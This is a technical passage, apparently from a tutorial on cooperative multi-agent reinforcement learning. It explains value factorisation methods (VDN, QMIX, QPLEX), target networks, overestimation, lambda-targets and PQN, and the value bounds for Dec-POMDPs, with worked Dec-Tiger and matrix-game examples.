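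The simplest way to guarantee IGM is to add the local values up. Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, introduced this method, usually shortened to VDN:

$$Q(\tau, a) = \sum_i Q_i(\tau_i, a_i), \qquad y = r + \gamma \sum_i \max_{a_i'} Q_i(\tau_i', a_i'; \theta^-).$$

Agent 1's choice affects only the term $Q_1$, so the sum is largest when every term is.

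*QMIX* replaces the sum with a small mixing network $f$ that takes the local values and puts out the joint value. The only requirement is that raising a local value never lowers the joint one:

$$Q(\tau, a) = f\big(Q_1(\tau_1, a_1), \dots, Q_n(\tau_n, a_n)\big), \qquad \frac{\partial f}{\partial Q_i} \ge 0.$$

If one agent in any joint action switches to its locally best action, its $Q_i$ rises or stays the same, and so does $f$. Once every agent has switched, no other joint action can have a higher value. This argument would fail for a mixing function such as $Q_1 - Q_2$, because the team would do best when agent 2 took its worst action. The mixing network therefore has non-negative weights, though its biases can have either sign. A separate network, discussed in a later section, generates the weights from the hidden state.

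VDN and QMIX both guarantee IGM, but some joint Q-functions that satisfy it have neither form. QPLEX covers the rest. It splits each local Q-function into the value of the agent's best action, $V_i$, and an advantage $A_i = Q_i - V_i$, which is zero for the best action and negative or zero for the others. Leaving out a rescaling that uses the joint history, it computes

$$Q(\tau, a) = \sum_i V_i(\tau_i) + \sum_i \lambda_i(\tau, a)\, A_i(\tau_i, a_i), \qquad \lambda_i > 0.$$

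The second sum can't be positive, and it is zero when every agent takes its best action, so the maximum in the target is the sum of the $V_i$. The weights $\lambda_i$ may depend on the joint action, which makes the function more flexible without making the maximum harder to compute. This flexibility can make training unstable. Li and colleagues found that the largest of these weights kept growing in training, and QPLEX's performance dropped sharply at around five million steps. Limiting the weights to between 0 and 1 made it stable.

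### One step, worked through

Suppose two agents receive a reward of 1, with $\gamma = 0.9$. The current network gives their chosen actions the values 2.0 and 1.0, and the target network's highest values at the next step are 1.5 and 2.5. The last row assumes that the Q-values are stored in a table and updated with a learning rate of 0.5.

| | Agent 1, own loss | Agent 2, own loss | VDN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
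| Current value | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 + 1.0 = 3.0 |
| Target | 1 + 0.9 × 1.5 = 2.35 | 1 + 0.9 × 2.5 = 3.25 | 1 + 0.9 × (1.5 + 2.5) = 4.6 |
| TD error | 0.35 | 2.25 | 1.6 |
| Values after the update | 2.175 | 2.125 | 2.8 and 1.8 |

When each agent has its own loss, agent 1 learns that its action was slightly better than expected, and agent 2 learns that its action was much better. The two targets add up to 5.6, which is 1 more than the VDN target, because each includes the full reward.

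VDN computes a single error, 1.6, and passes it in full to both agents. The derivative of a sum with respect to each of its terms is 1, so both local values rise by the same 0.8. Agent 1's value becomes 2.8, above the 2.35 that its target would be if the agent learned alone. This is acceptable because VDN needs only the sum to be right, and the sum now equals its target of 4.6.

QMIX would divide the error unequally between the agents. If the mixing network multiplied agent 1's value by 0.5 and agent 2's by 1.5 at both steps and added no bias, the joint value would be 2.5, the target $1 + 0.9 \times 4.5 = 5.05$ and the error 2.55. Each agent receives the error multiplied by its own weight, so agent 2's value would move three times as far as agent 1's.

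It takes data from many steps to show which agent deserves the credit for a reward. Suppose that in a one-step task the team earns 1 if agent 1 chooses A and 0 otherwise, whatever agent 2 does. Half of the replay buffer comes from a period when both agents chose A 90% of the time, and half from a period when both chose B 90% of the time. When agent 2 chose A, agent 1 also chose A in 82% of cases. Agent 2's own loss therefore gives A a value of 0.82 and B a value of 0.18, although its choice doesn't affect the reward. VDN fits the rewards for all four action combinations with the sum of the two agents' values, which is possible only if agent 1's values for A and B differ by 1 and agent 2's are equal.

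Sunehag and colleagues call the misleading signal in such cases a spurious reward. They tested VDN on two-player maze games in which each agent saw only a small window around itself. VDN did much better than separate learning and better than a single controller choosing both agents' actions. The controller often made one agent active and the other "lazy", because the weaker agent's exploration got in the way of the stronger one and lowered the team's reward.

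Later work avoids the joint maximum without factorising. Bhati, Kadkol and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Asymmetric DQN*, train a joint network that evaluates only the joint action the agents would choose next, each from its own $Q_i$. Every $Q_i$ then trains towards the same joint target. In the example above, if the joint network's value for the next step were 4.0, both agents would have a target of 4.6, and each local value would estimate the team's return. They prove that an idealised version, which evaluates the team exactly and changes one agent's policy at a time, ends at a joint policy that no agent can improve alone, though this policy can still be worse than the best joint policy. Their method beat strong factorisation methods on every layout of a partially observable cooking game and was competitive on most maps of a StarCraft-like benchmark, but did worse where the battles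 were very random.

### The training step

Here is the whole update for VDN with a recurrent network. The network's input and the mask $m$ are the same as in the earlier sections.

```
sample a batch of episodes and pad them to the same length L

for every episode and agent i:
    z_i ← 0;  z⁻_i ← 0                      # hidden vectors, reset once
    for t = 0 to L−1:
        x ← (o_i[t], a_i[t−1], label of i)
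        q_i[t],  z_i  ← network(x, z_i;  θ)
        q⁻_i[t], z⁻_i ← network(x, z⁻_i; θ⁻)   # no gradient

for every episode and every step t with m[t] = 1:
    Q[t] ← sum over i of q_i[t] at the recorded action a_i[t]
    if the episode ended at t:
        y[t] ← r[t]
    else:
        y[t] ← r[t] + γ × sum over i of
               (largest q⁻_i[t+1] among available actions)

loss ← sum of m[t] × (y[t] − Q[t])²  /  sum of m[t]
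change θ by one gradient step on the loss, back through all the z_i

every C updates:          θ⁻ ← θ
or after every update:    θ⁻ ← (1−κ) θ⁻ + κ θ
```

Both networks process the same episode from its first step, each with its own hidden vectors. The target for step $t$ uses the target network's values at step $t+1$, which are computed from the history $\tau'$. Resetting the hidden vectors at every time step would make the agents reactive, because their values would depend only on the latest observation.

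The target's history is easy to get slightly wrong. In CleanMARL's recurrent VDN code, the target network starts with an empty hidden vector and receives only the "next observation" of each step, so its history lacks the first observation of the sequence. This matters little in the middle of an episode, but in the T-shaped maze the first observation is the clue, so the target network never receives it.

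The targets are held constant, so the gradient with respect to $\theta$ flows only through $Q[t]$. From there it flows back through the earlier hidden vectors, which is called backpropagation through time.

At the last step of an episode, the target is the reward alone. If the episode ended only because of a time limit, the target should still include the value of the last observation, but only one of CleanMARL's implementations adds it. The others treat the time limit as a real ending, which underestimates the value of the last steps.

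The last two lines of the pseudocode are alternatives. With copying, the target network stays fixed for $C$ updates and then takes on the current network's weights. With blending, it moves slightly towards the current network after every update. If $\kappa = 0.005$, the target network's weights from 200 updates ago still make up 37% of its present weights, so it lags the current network by a few hundred updates.

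### Why a moving target causes trouble

If the targets also used the current weights $\theta$, each update would change the target. Raising $Q(\tau, a)$ usually raises the values at $\tau'$ too, because $\tau'$ is $\tau$ plus one step and the network processes both with the same weights. The target then rises, the error stays positive, and the next update raises both values again.

A network with one weight $w$ is enough to show this. Suppose it gives the value $w$ to a history $\tau$ and $2w$ to the next history $\tau'$. All rewards are 0 and the episode ends after $\tau'$, so the correct weight is $w = 0$. Suppose also that $w$ starts at 1, $\gamma = 0.9$ and the learning rate is 0.1. An update at $\tau$ has the target $0.9 \times 2w = 1.8w$, so it adds $0.1 \times (1.8w - w) = 0.08w$ to $w$. After 50 such updates in a row, $w$ is about 47. With a target network whose weight $w^-$ stays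 at 1, the target stays at 1.8, and $w$ is about 1.80 after 50 updates.

The error disappears when the learner also trains on $\tau'$, where the target is 0. Each of those updates multiplies $w$ by 0.6, which more than cancels an update at $\tau$. The target network limits how far the value can grow before that happens, but it doesn't remove the cause. If the learner never sampled $\tau'$, each copy to the target network would multiply the target by 1.8, and the values would grow without limit.

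Following the episodes as they happen would visit $\tau$ and $\tau'$ equally often, so the danger in this example comes from the uneven sampling. *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning* (Gallici, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) identifies two general sources of instability. One is this mismatch between the distribution of the data and that of the policy whose values the network is learning. The other is the curvature of a nonlinear network, because a step that is right for the current weights can be wrong a short distance away. Small enough gradient steps on an ordinary loss would reduce it, but TD updates have no such guarantee because they aren't the gradient of any fixed objective.

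The stability costs time. With one-step targets and a frozen target network, a table can pass a reward back by only one step per copy. If a task has 60 steps, rewards the team only at the end and copies the weights every 200 episodes, the reward takes roughly 12,000 episodes to affect the first action. (A network can be faster, because changing the value of one history also changes that of similar ones.)

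### Overestimated maxima and double Q-learning

Taking the maximum in the target also biases it upward, and the bias is worse for a team. Suppose an agent has three actions, all worth 0, and the network's estimate of each is independently off by +1 or −1 with equal probability. The largest estimate is −1 only if all three are, which happens one time in eight, so its average is $7/8 - 1/8 = 0.75$ instead of 0. VDN sums the maxima of all its agents, so with five agents the excess is 3.75. This error then passes into the targets of earlier steps. If every step added the same excess, the error would build up to $3.75\gamma/(1-\gamma) = 33.75$ with $\gamma = 0.9$.

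Double Q-learning separates the choice of the next action from its evaluation. The current network chooses and the target network supplies the value:

$$y = r + \gamma \sum_i Q_i\Big(\tau_i',\; \arg\max_{a_i'} Q_i(\tau_i', a_i'; \theta);\; \theta^-\Big).$$

If the two networks' errors were independent, one network's value for an action that the other overestimates would be unbiased, and the average excess in the example would be 0. But the target network is an earlier version of the current one, so they share some errors and part of the bias remains.

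In the two-agent step above, suppose the current network selects a different next action for agent 2, which the target network values at 1.8, compared with 2.5 for the original action. The target falls from 4.6 to $1 + 0.9 \times (1.5 + 1.8) = 3.97$, and the shared error falls from 1.6 to 0.97. QMIX can also select actions with the current networks and evaluate them with the target networks, because its target already has two stages. The local networks select the next actions, and the target's mixing network evaluates them together.

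Li and colleagues argue that overestimation is only part of the problem when teams learn Q-values. They found errors concentrated on joint actions that the team has rarely or never tried, whereas the usual account assumes that errors are spread evenly over the actions. They also split the total error in a Q-value into parts. In both QMIX and an unfactorised joint Q-function, errors in the target were larger than errors in fitting the target, and did not shrink much during training.

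QMIX has one protection against targets that are too high. Because no weight in its mixing network is negative, an update toward such a target raises every agent's local value for its part of the joint action. The agents then take that joint action more often, and real rewards correct the error. If weights could be negative, the update could lower some agent's local value, so the team would try the joint action less often and the error would persist. Li and colleagues prove that this self-correction requires a mixing function that never decreases in any local value, which could explain why more flexible functions often do worse in complex tasks.

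Their own remedy is to train several separate local networks for each agent and use the mean of the networks' values in the target, which reduces the random part of the error. The mixing network needs no duplicates because it doesn't take actions as input. Performance improved as they added networks. Making QMIX's networks larger lowered performance, so the extra weights alone don't explain the gain.

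### Targets over several steps

A target can also rely less on the network by using more of the rewards that the team actually received. The most common version for Q-learning mixes targets of all lengths, with a parameter $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, and computes them backwards from the end of the episode:

$$y^t = r^t + \gamma\left[\lambda\, y^{t+1} + (1 - \lambda) \max_{a'} Q(\tau^{t+1}, a'; \theta^-)\right],$$

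with $y^t = r^t$ at the last step. With $\lambda = 0$ this is the ordinary one-step target, and with $\lambda = 1$ it is the sum of the remaining rewards.

The three-step Dec-Tiger episode from the replay buffer had rewards of −2, −2 and +9. The table gives its undiscounted targets, first for a target network that outputs only zeros and then for a trained one. The trained network's maxima are 2.31 at step 1 and 5.68 at step 2. These are the correct averages given what agent 1 has heard.

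| Target network | Step | $\lambda = 0$ | $\lambda = 0.5$ | $\lambda = 1$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All zeros | 0 | −2 | −0.75 | 5 |
| All zeros | 1 | −2 | 2.5 | 7 |
| Trained | 0 | 0.31 | 1.82 | 5 |
| Trained | 1 | 3.68 | 5.34 | 7 |
| Either | 2 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

A large $\lambda$ helps early in training, when the one-step targets for the first two steps contain only the penalty for listening but the longer targets already reflect the treasure. Once the network is accurate, a large $\lambda$ adds noise. The correct value at the start is 0.31, which the one-step target matches, while the full sum of 5 reflects how well this particular episode went. The longer targets also go out of date as the policies change, as discussed for replay.

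Li and colleagues show that if every update adds an error of at most $\varepsilon$ to the Q-function, the accumulated effect on the targets is at most of the order of $\varepsilon\gamma(1-\lambda)/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, this is $99\varepsilon$ for one-step targets and about $20\varepsilon$ for $\lambda = 0.8$. The bound assumes a fixed behaviour policy, under which the method converges to a biased answer. In their tests of QMIX on SMACv2, a set of StarCraft battles with random units and starting positions, large values of $\lambda$ learned faster at first but sometimes ended up performing worse than smaller ones.

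They therefore started with $\lambda = 1$ and lowered it during training. Combining this with averaged targets improved QMIX on all 15 maps they tried, most clearly on those where QMIX rarely won, such as battles of 20 units against 23. Each change also helped on its own, but less than the two together.

### Learning without a target network or a large buffer

Researchers added the target network and the replay buffer to deep Q-learning to keep training stable. Gallici and colleagues asked whether a simpler method could keep it stable. Their parallelised Q-network (PQN) algorithm has no target network and keeps only the latest data instead of a replay buffer.

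The first is layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of a hidden layer's $k$ outputs from each output and divides by their standard deviation. Scaling the result by $1/\sqrt{k}$ gives a vector of length at most 1, whatever the input. The problem in the one-weight example was that the feature of $\tau'$ was twice as large as that of $\tau$. If both features had size 1, an update at $\tau$ would have target $0.9w$ and multiply $w$ by 0.99, so $w$ would shrink towards the correct value without any updates at $\tau'$.

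Gallici and colleagues prove a general version for a network with one normalised hidden layer. As the layer gets wider, the instability from the network's curvature disappears. The instability from mismatched data shrinks to a remainder that depends only on the last layer's weights, and a mild penalty on large weights removes this remainder. Beyond some finite width, TD learning then converges even on data from a different policy, though the fixed point it reaches need not equal the true Q-function. The proof does not cover recurrent networks trained on histories, but the same normalisation can be added to them.

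On Baird's counterexample, a small MDP designed to make TD learning diverge, combining normalisation with the penalty kept the values stable. Normalisation contributed most of this stability, and the penalty was unnecessary in all the other experiments.

The second change is to run many copies of the environment at once. For example, PQN plays 128 games in parallel for 128 steps each, trains on those 16,384 steps in random batches for a few passes, then discards them and collects new ones. Batches drawn from many games are varied enough without a replay buffer, and they reflect the current policy's behaviour. The data still don't match the learned policy exactly, because the agents explore, and at the start of training they act entirely at random. PQN also uses $\lambda$-targets, computed from the current weights.

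Recurrent networks also become easier to train, because stored hidden vectors have little time to go stale and the learner needs no burn-in.

In single-agent Atari games, PQN reached a median score of 245% of human level across 57 games after two hours of training per game. Rainbow, a much more elaborate descendant of DQN, reached 230% in about 100 hours. PQN used twice as many frames, 400 million against 200 million, so its advantage is in computing time. Removing normalisation or replacing the $\lambda$-targets with one-step targets worsened performance. When Gallici and colleagues restored a standard buffer of a million steps, the final score didn't change but training took about six times longer. *Hadamax Encoding* (2025) builds on PQN and changes the layers that process the images.

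The case for teams rests partly on memory. A buffer has to hold the observations of every agent, and in SMAX, a version of the StarCraft battles that runs entirely on a graphics processor, its size grows with the square of the number of agents. With 20 or more agents it can fill a typical 10-gigabyte processor. Gallici and colleagues combined PQN with VDN's sum of local values and tested it on three team tasks:

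| Task | Input to the agents' networks | Result for PQN with VDN |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SMAX | Histories, through a recurrent network | Higher win rate than QMIX and MAPPO over nine maps |
| Overcooked, a cooking game | Current observation | Higher return than VDN with a replay buffer, and than PPO |
| Hanabi, a card game with hidden hands | No recurrent network | About 24 points out of 25, with far fewer samples than MAPPO |

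Like PQN, PPO and its multi-agent version MAPPO train on fresh data, so they need no large replay buffer. On the hardest SMAX maps, PQN learned to coordinate in about 10 minutes, while QMIX took an hour. The comparison left out maps with more than 20 agents because QMIX could not run on them.

Only the SMAX experiments test recurrent networks on local histories, the combination that matters most for a Dec-POMDP. There, PQN used QMIX's recurrent architecture, but with fresh data instead of a buffer, a plain sum instead of the mixing network, normalisation and $\lambda$-targets. The result shows that a team can learn well without a target network or a large buffer, but not which change was responsible. The SMAX settings also list batch normalisation, which rescales each unit using the whole batch, whereas the convergence proof is for layer normalisation.

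PQN depends on a simulator that can run many games with little compute. CleanMARL's documentation warns that, for buffer-based methods, playing more games in parallel without increasing the number of updates per program step means fewer updates per game, which can reduce performance. The usual remedy, which PQN also uses, is to make several passes over the data at each step. When experience is slow or expensive to collect, a buffer that replays each episode many times still has the advantage of needing fewer new episodes.

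## What the learned joint values estimate

Even when the Q-function takes histories instead of states as input, the values it learns to estimate depend on what the agents know when they choose actions, because the target still contains a maximum over next actions.

### The value of a central controller

If the joint Q-function can take any form, taking the maximum in its target assumes a central controller that knows the whole joint history. Amato gives the same update for training such a controller. A learner that reduces the error to zero has solved the Bellman equation for joint histories. Oliehoek and colleagues call the solution $Q_{\text{POMDP}}$, because the controller faces an ordinary single-agent POMDP.

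In the version of Dec-Tiger where opening a door ends the episode, this controller earns 15.20 on average. Two agents who cannot pool their sounds can both listen five times, and then each can open the door opposite the side where it heard the tiger more often. Each agent is then right with probability 0.973, and the team earns 3.73 on average. Another decentralised plan may earn more, but none can average more than 15.20.

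### Three upper bounds

Oliehoek and colleagues rank four Q-functions, each the best achievable value under a different assumption about what the agents know. The last column gives the value of listening first in the original Dec-Tiger with three steps and no discounting, where the episode continues after a door opens.

| Q-function | What the agents know when they act | Value of listening first |
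| --- | --- | --- |
| $Q^*$ | Their own histories only | 5.19 |
| $Q_{\text{BG}}$ | Also everyone's histories up to the previous step | 8.82 |
| $Q_{\text{POMDP}}$ | The whole joint history | 13.02 |
| $Q_{\text{MDP}}$ | The state, from the next step on | 38 |

The figures come from four different plans:

- For $Q_{\text{MDP}}$, the agents pay 2 to listen, then see the tiger and collect 20 in each of the two remaining steps.
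- For $Q_{\text{POMDP}}$, they listen twice, pool their four sounds and open a door together unless the sounds are tied.
- For $Q_{\text{BG}}$, they also listen twice, but before the last step they learn only each other's first sound. If the first sounds agreed, both open the opposite door, and otherwise both listen.
- For $Q^*$, each agent listens twice and opens a door only if its own two sounds agree.

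The "BG" stands for Bayesian game, a one-shot game in which each player has some private information. Here the private information is each agent's latest observation. The general ranking is

$$Q^* \le Q_{\text{BG}} \le Q_{\text{POMDP}} \le Q_{\text{MDP}}.$$

To prove the first two inequalities, Oliehoek and colleagues consider a team that shares its observations after a delay of $k$ steps. A delay of 0 gives $Q_{\text{POMDP}}$, a delay of 1 gives $Q_{\text{BG}}$, and a delay as long as the episode gives $Q^*$. A longer delay can never raise the value, because agents who receive information earlier can ignore it until later.

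They also tested how much the optimistic values harm the policy. They used each Q-function to build a policy for the decentralised team one time step at a time, choosing the pair of decision rules, one per agent, with the highest average Q-value over the joint histories that could have occurred. With three steps, all three approximations led to the optimal return of 5.19. With four steps, $Q_{\text{POMDP}}$ and $Q_{\text{BG}}$ again gave the optimum, 4.80, but $Q_{\text{MDP}}$ gave only 3.19. Its policy opened a door after two matching sounds, whereas the optimal policy waits for three.

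A tighter bound does not always give a better policy. When the tiger started on the left with probability 0.8, $Q_{\text{MDP}}$ and $Q_{\text{BG}}$ both led to the optimal four-step policy, but $Q_{\text{POMDP}}$ did not.

Tighter bounds make an exact search much faster, because the search can discard a partial plan once even its optimistic value is too low. For four-step Dec-Tiger, the search took five days with $Q_{\text{MDP}}$, 99 minutes with $Q_{\text{POMDP}}$ and 53 minutes with $Q_{\text{BG}}$.

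$Q_{\text{POMDP}}$ also gives actions no credit for helping an agent find out what its teammates have observed, because a central controller already has this information. But decentralised agents may need it to coordinate.

### Why the best value depends on the past policy

Oliehoek and colleagues prove that the best value a decentralised team can get after $\tau$ and $a$ depends on how the team has behaved so far. Unless that behaviour is specified, there is no function $Q^*(\tau, a)$ to train towards.

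At the last step there is no difficulty, because the value is just the expected reward, $R(\tau, a)$. One step earlier, the value is

$$R(\tau, a) + \sum_{o'} P(o' \mid \tau, a)\, Q^*(\tau', \delta(\tau')),$$

where $\delta$ is the decision rule the team will use at the next step. (Discounting is left out.) A central controller could choose the best action for each $\tau'$ separately. In a decentralised team, $\delta$ consists of one rule per agent, and agent $i$ must take the same action after $\tau_i'$ whatever its teammates have seen. The best rule is therefore a compromise over all the joint histories that might have occurred:

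$$\delta = \arg\max_{\delta} \sum_{\tau'} P(\tau' \mid \varphi)\, Q^*(\tau', \delta(\tau')).$$

Here $\varphi$ is the past policy, the rules the agents have followed up to and including the current step, and it determines the weights $P(\tau' \mid \varphi)$. Many past policies are consistent with the same $\tau$ and $a$ but can lead to different compromises, so the same pair can have several best values.

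In a three-step version of Dec-Tiger that ends when a door opens, both agents might listen first, with agent 1 hearing the tiger on the left and agent 2 hearing it on the right. If both then listen again, the value of that second joint action depends on what the agents would have done after hearing other sounds.

Suppose first that both agents would have listened again whatever they heard. The best rule for the last step is then the one behind the figure of 5.19, where each agent opens a door only if its two sounds agree. This rule is good on average but bad after opposite first sounds, because the agents already lean towards different doors. With probability 0.1275 they open different doors. With probability 0.7225 only the agent that is right opens one, with probability 0.0225 only the agent that is wrong does, and otherwise both listen. The value is

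$$-2 - 12.75 + 6.50 - 2.27 - 0.26 = -10.78.$$

Now suppose that agent 1 would have opened a door if it had heard right, and agent 2 would have opened one if it had heard left. The joint history and joint action are the same as before. But any other pair of sounds would have ended the episode, so when it continues, each agent knows what the other heard. Their first sounds cancel out, so the best they can do is listen once more, and the value is now −4.

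The second past policy is poor overall, but −10.78 and −4 are each correct for their own past policy, and a function $Q^*(\tau, a)$ could give the pair only one value. The belief about the tiger is 0.5 in both cases. $Q_{\text{POMDP}}$ gives the pair a single value, 10.82, because a central controller hears both sounds and does not have to compromise.

Oliehoek and colleagues give two ways to make the value well defined. The first uses the Q-function of a fixed optimal joint policy. This requires knowing the solution in advance, and the values can be misleading after a mistake because the policy continues as if the mistake had not happened. The second makes the past policy an input, $Q^*(\tau, \varphi)$, which gives the best value even after histories that an optimal team would never reach.

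The ambiguity affects only the best value. If the agents' policies $\pi$ are fixed, each joint history determines their next actions, so $Q^\pi(\tau, a)$ is well defined. The method of Bhati and colleagues evaluates the joint action that the agents would choose next, and is meant to estimate this function.

### What independent learners estimate

An independent learner never sees $\tau$, so its Q-function averages over whatever its teammates did in the data. Amato writes the result as

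$$Q_i(\tau_i, a_i) = \sum_{\tau, a} \hat{P}(\tau, a \mid \tau_i, a_i)\left[r + \gamma \sum_{o_i'} \hat{P}(o_i' \mid \tau, a) \max_{a_i'} Q_i(\tau_i', a_i')\right],$$

where $\hat{P}$ is how often something happened in the data. If the teammates keep their policies fixed, this is the Bellman equation of the POMDP in Nair and colleagues' planning method, and agent $i$ learns the best response to them. If the agents take turns, each learning while the others stay fixed, the team reaches a local optimum, but the agents need some way to agree on whose turn it is.

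If all the agents learn at once, the POMDP each one faces keeps changing. Amato calls it an open question which assumptions would make independent Q-learning converge, and what it would converge to. Even correct local values may not be enough for agents to coordinate. In Omidshafiei and colleagues' example of two equally good joint actions, both of an agent's actions can have the same local value, so the agents can't use these values to settle on the same joint action.

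A one-step game makes the averaging visible. Two agents each choose A, B or C, and the team receives:

| | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 8 | −12 | −12 |
| B | −12 | 0 | 0 |
| C | −12 | 0 | 0 |

If agent 2 chooses at random, agent 1's expected reward is $(8 - 12 - 12)/3 = -5.33$ for A and −4 for B or C. Agent 1 therefore chooses A less often, which lowers A's expected reward for agent 2 as well. A is the better choice only if the other agent picks it more than 37.5% of the time, so independent learners that start with random actions usually end up with a reward of 0 instead of 8.

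### What factorised learners estimate

A factorised learner uses the joint loss but restricts the form of $Q(\tau, a)$, and it faces two separate obstacles.

The first is that each agent has less information than the central controller. If a factorised Q-function had zero TD error everywhere, it would equal $Q_{\text{POMDP}}$, and IGM would then require the agents' separate best actions to match the controller's choices. In Dec-Tiger they can't always match. After each agent has heard one sound, the controller opens the right-hand door if both heard the tiger on the left, but listens again if they heard it on different sides. If agent 1 heard it on the left, it would need to open the door in the first case and listen in the second, but its local Q-function has the same input in both.

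Some error therefore always remains, and the replay buffer affects how it is spread across histories, because the loss gives more weight to histories that occur often. Under IGM, the maximum in the target is the value that the network assigns to the agents' own local choices at $\tau'$, so it estimates the return the current team would get, distorted by fitting errors, rather than the value of a controller that sees everything.

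The second obstacle is the form of the joint value function, which matters even without hidden information. The one-step game isolates this problem because it has only one joint history. The table shows the fits to the game's payoffs when all nine joint actions are equally common in the data. VDN's sum has a single best fit, while QMIX's less restrictive monotone form leaves two plausible ones.

| Joint action | Payoff | VDN | QMIX, A ranked lowest | QMIX, A ranked highest |
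| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both choose A | 8 | −6.22 | −8 | 8 |
| One chooses A | −12 | −4.89 | −8 | −6 |
| Neither chooses A | 0 | −3.56 | 0 | −6 |
| Total squared error | | 455 | 320 | 288 |

VDN gives its lowest value to the best joint action because it can only represent A as a bad choice on average. QMIX can represent the right choice, and in this game the fit that does so has a smaller error than the fit that ranks A lowest. But early in training, when the partner acts at random, A looks worse than B, which pushes QMIX towards the second fit. Once the agents prefer B or C, most new data come from those actions, and this fit matches those data exactly.

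Wang and colleagues used a harder version of the game, in which (B, B) and (C, C) give a reward of 6 instead of 0. The fit that ranks A highest has a total error of 486, while a fit that ranks A lowest has an error of 344. Even the closest function of QMIX's form therefore has its highest value at a joint action with a reward of 6.

QPLEX can represent either game exactly. One solution for the original game has $V_1 + V_2 = 8$ and gives each agent an advantage of −1 for B and C. If one agent deviates from (A, A), a weight of 20 on its advantage gives $8 - 20 = -12$. If neither agent chooses A, a weight of 4 on each advantage gives $8 - 4 - 4 = 0$. Wang and colleagues report that QPLEX learned the optimal policy in these games.

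### Stable points

A method that can represent the best solution may still not reach it in training. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied where training stops in factorised methods. In these methods, the loss depends on the joint action the agents currently prefer. For example, that action affects which data they collect, and in QPLEX it determines which local values count as $V_i$. Tao and colleagues call a joint action a stable point if minimising the loss it produces leaves the agents preferring that same action.

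QPLEX has a bad stable point in the original game. Suppose both agents prefer B. The value of (B, B) is then $v = V_1 + V_2$, and no other joint action, including (A, A), can have a higher value. QPLEX can still fit every payoff below $v$ exactly, so the only errors are at (B, B) and (A, A), where the payoffs are 0 and 8. The total squared error is $v^2 + (8 - v)^2$, which is smallest at $v = 4$. To raise the value of (A, A) to $v$, the learner shrinks its weights $\lambda_i$ to almost nothing. The error at (A, A) affects the agents' local values for A only through these weights, so the agents get no signal to prefer A and stay at B.

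In the example games that Tao and colleagues analyse, including one that is easy for QMIX, QPLEX has three stable points, only one of which is optimal. They also found that Weighted QMIX, which gives less weight to poor joint actions, sometimes does not stay at the optimum even when it starts there. ResQ, which adds a correction that can only lower values, has the optimum as its only stable point, but other solutions fit equally well, so training can drift away from the optimum.

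One remedy is to factorise in several rounds. The first round works as usual. In the second, the target for each joint action is the amount by which its value exceeds that of the first round's choice, or 0 if it does not. In a version of the game where (A, A) has a reward of 8, (B, B) has 3 and (C, C) has 5, the first round picks (C, C). The second round's targets are then 3 for (A, A) and 0 for everything else, so the maximum is easy to find with a monotone function. The rounds stop when the choice no longer improves.

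Tao and colleagues tested the multi-round method on a task where eight predators chase prey. At least two predators must act together to catch one, which earns a reward of 10, and the team is penalised when a predator tries alone. With no penalty, all the methods did well. As the penalty grew, most of the others stopped trying to catch anything and earned about 0, while the multi-round method still performed best at the largest penalty, −5. On StarCraft battles, it was among the best methods in six scenarios, compared with three for QMIX and one for QPLEX. Its advantage over a single round was small there, which Tao and colleagues attribute to one unit's action rarely changing the outcome much. Extreme payoffs like those in the matrix game are therefore a poor guide to how often QMIX fails on such benchmarks.

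The comparison with the other methods is also not quite equal, because in each round every agent's network receives the previous round's joint action, and a joint Q-function decides when to stop. Tao and colleagues describe the method as a form of communication between agents and credit part of its StarCraft gains to this extra information. A Dec-POMDP team without a communication channel could not run it.

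### Values over distributions of histories

The proof that $Q^*(\tau, a)$ is ambiguous also suggests an exact solution. The past policy $\varphi$ enters the calculation only through the probabilities $P(\tau \mid \varphi)$, so two past policies that produce the same probabilities have the same best continuation. One can therefore replace the policy with the distribution $\eta(\tau) = P(\tau \mid \varphi)$. Oliehoek showed in 2013 that this distribution is a sufficient statistic for planning. Dibangoye and co-authors, who call it an occupancy state, used it to turn the Dec-POMDP into an MDP.

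In this MDP, the state is the distribution and the action is a complete decision rule for the team, $\delta = (\delta_1, \dots, \delta_n)$. The Bellman equation becomes

$$Q^*(\eta, \delta) = \sum_\tau \eta(\tau)\, R(\tau, \delta(\tau)) + \gamma \max_{\delta'} Q^*(\eta', \delta'),$$

where the next distribution gives each new joint history the probability

$$\eta'(\tau, a, o') = \eta(\tau)\, P(o' \mid \tau, a) \quad \text{if } a = \delta(\tau), \text{ and 0 otherwise.}$$

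The maximum now ranges over rules that each agent can follow using only its own history, so the solution is a value that a decentralised team can achieve. The agents can know $\eta$ without observing anything, because it depends only on the model and on the policies they agreed on beforehand.

In Dec-Tiger, after both agents have listened once, each of the two joint histories where the sounds agree has probability 0.3725 under $\eta$, and each of the two where they differ has probability 0.1275. If both agents listen again whatever they heard, the episode continues after all four joint histories. Under the other past policy in the example above, it continues after only one of them. The values −10.78 and −4 correspond to these two distributions.

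This takes a great deal of computation, however, because the number of decision rules grows very quickly. At the fourth step of Dec-Tiger, each agent has eight possible sequences of sounds and so $3^8 = 6{,}561$ rules, which makes 43 million pairs. Without shortcuts, a planner would have to search these pairs for each of the 4.8 million joint policies the team could have followed in the first three steps. According to Sinha and colleagues, a planner that Dibangoye and co-authors published in 2016 reduces the work by grouping similar histories and keeping only a sliding window of recent steps, and a 2024 planner takes a similar approach. They add that both can handle only short windows, because the number of histories still grows exponentially.

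Dibangoye and Buffet turned the idea into a learning method in 2018. It uses a mixed-integer linear program instead of searching through all decision rules, and they reported near-optimal results on small standard problems. Deep Q-learning with a replay buffer does not fit this approach easily, because the exact value depends on the whole distribution of joint histories at a step, while each stored step contains only one joint history and what followed it. The buffer also mixes episodes from many past policies, each with a different distribution.

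## Using the state as an extra input during training

Training usually takes place in a simulator, where the state is available. A learner that uses only histories appears to waste this information. In Dec-Tiger, the replay buffer could record the tiger's position at every step, but such a learner would have to infer it from noisy sounds and rewards. A learner can instead take both the history and the state as input. The case against state-based values doesn't rule this out, because it concerned learners that replace the history with the state.

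### The value of a history and a state together

The history-state value $Q^\pi(\tau, s, a)$ is the team's expected return when the joint history is $\tau$, the state happens to be $s$, and the agents take joint action $a$ and then follow their policies $\pi$. It satisfies

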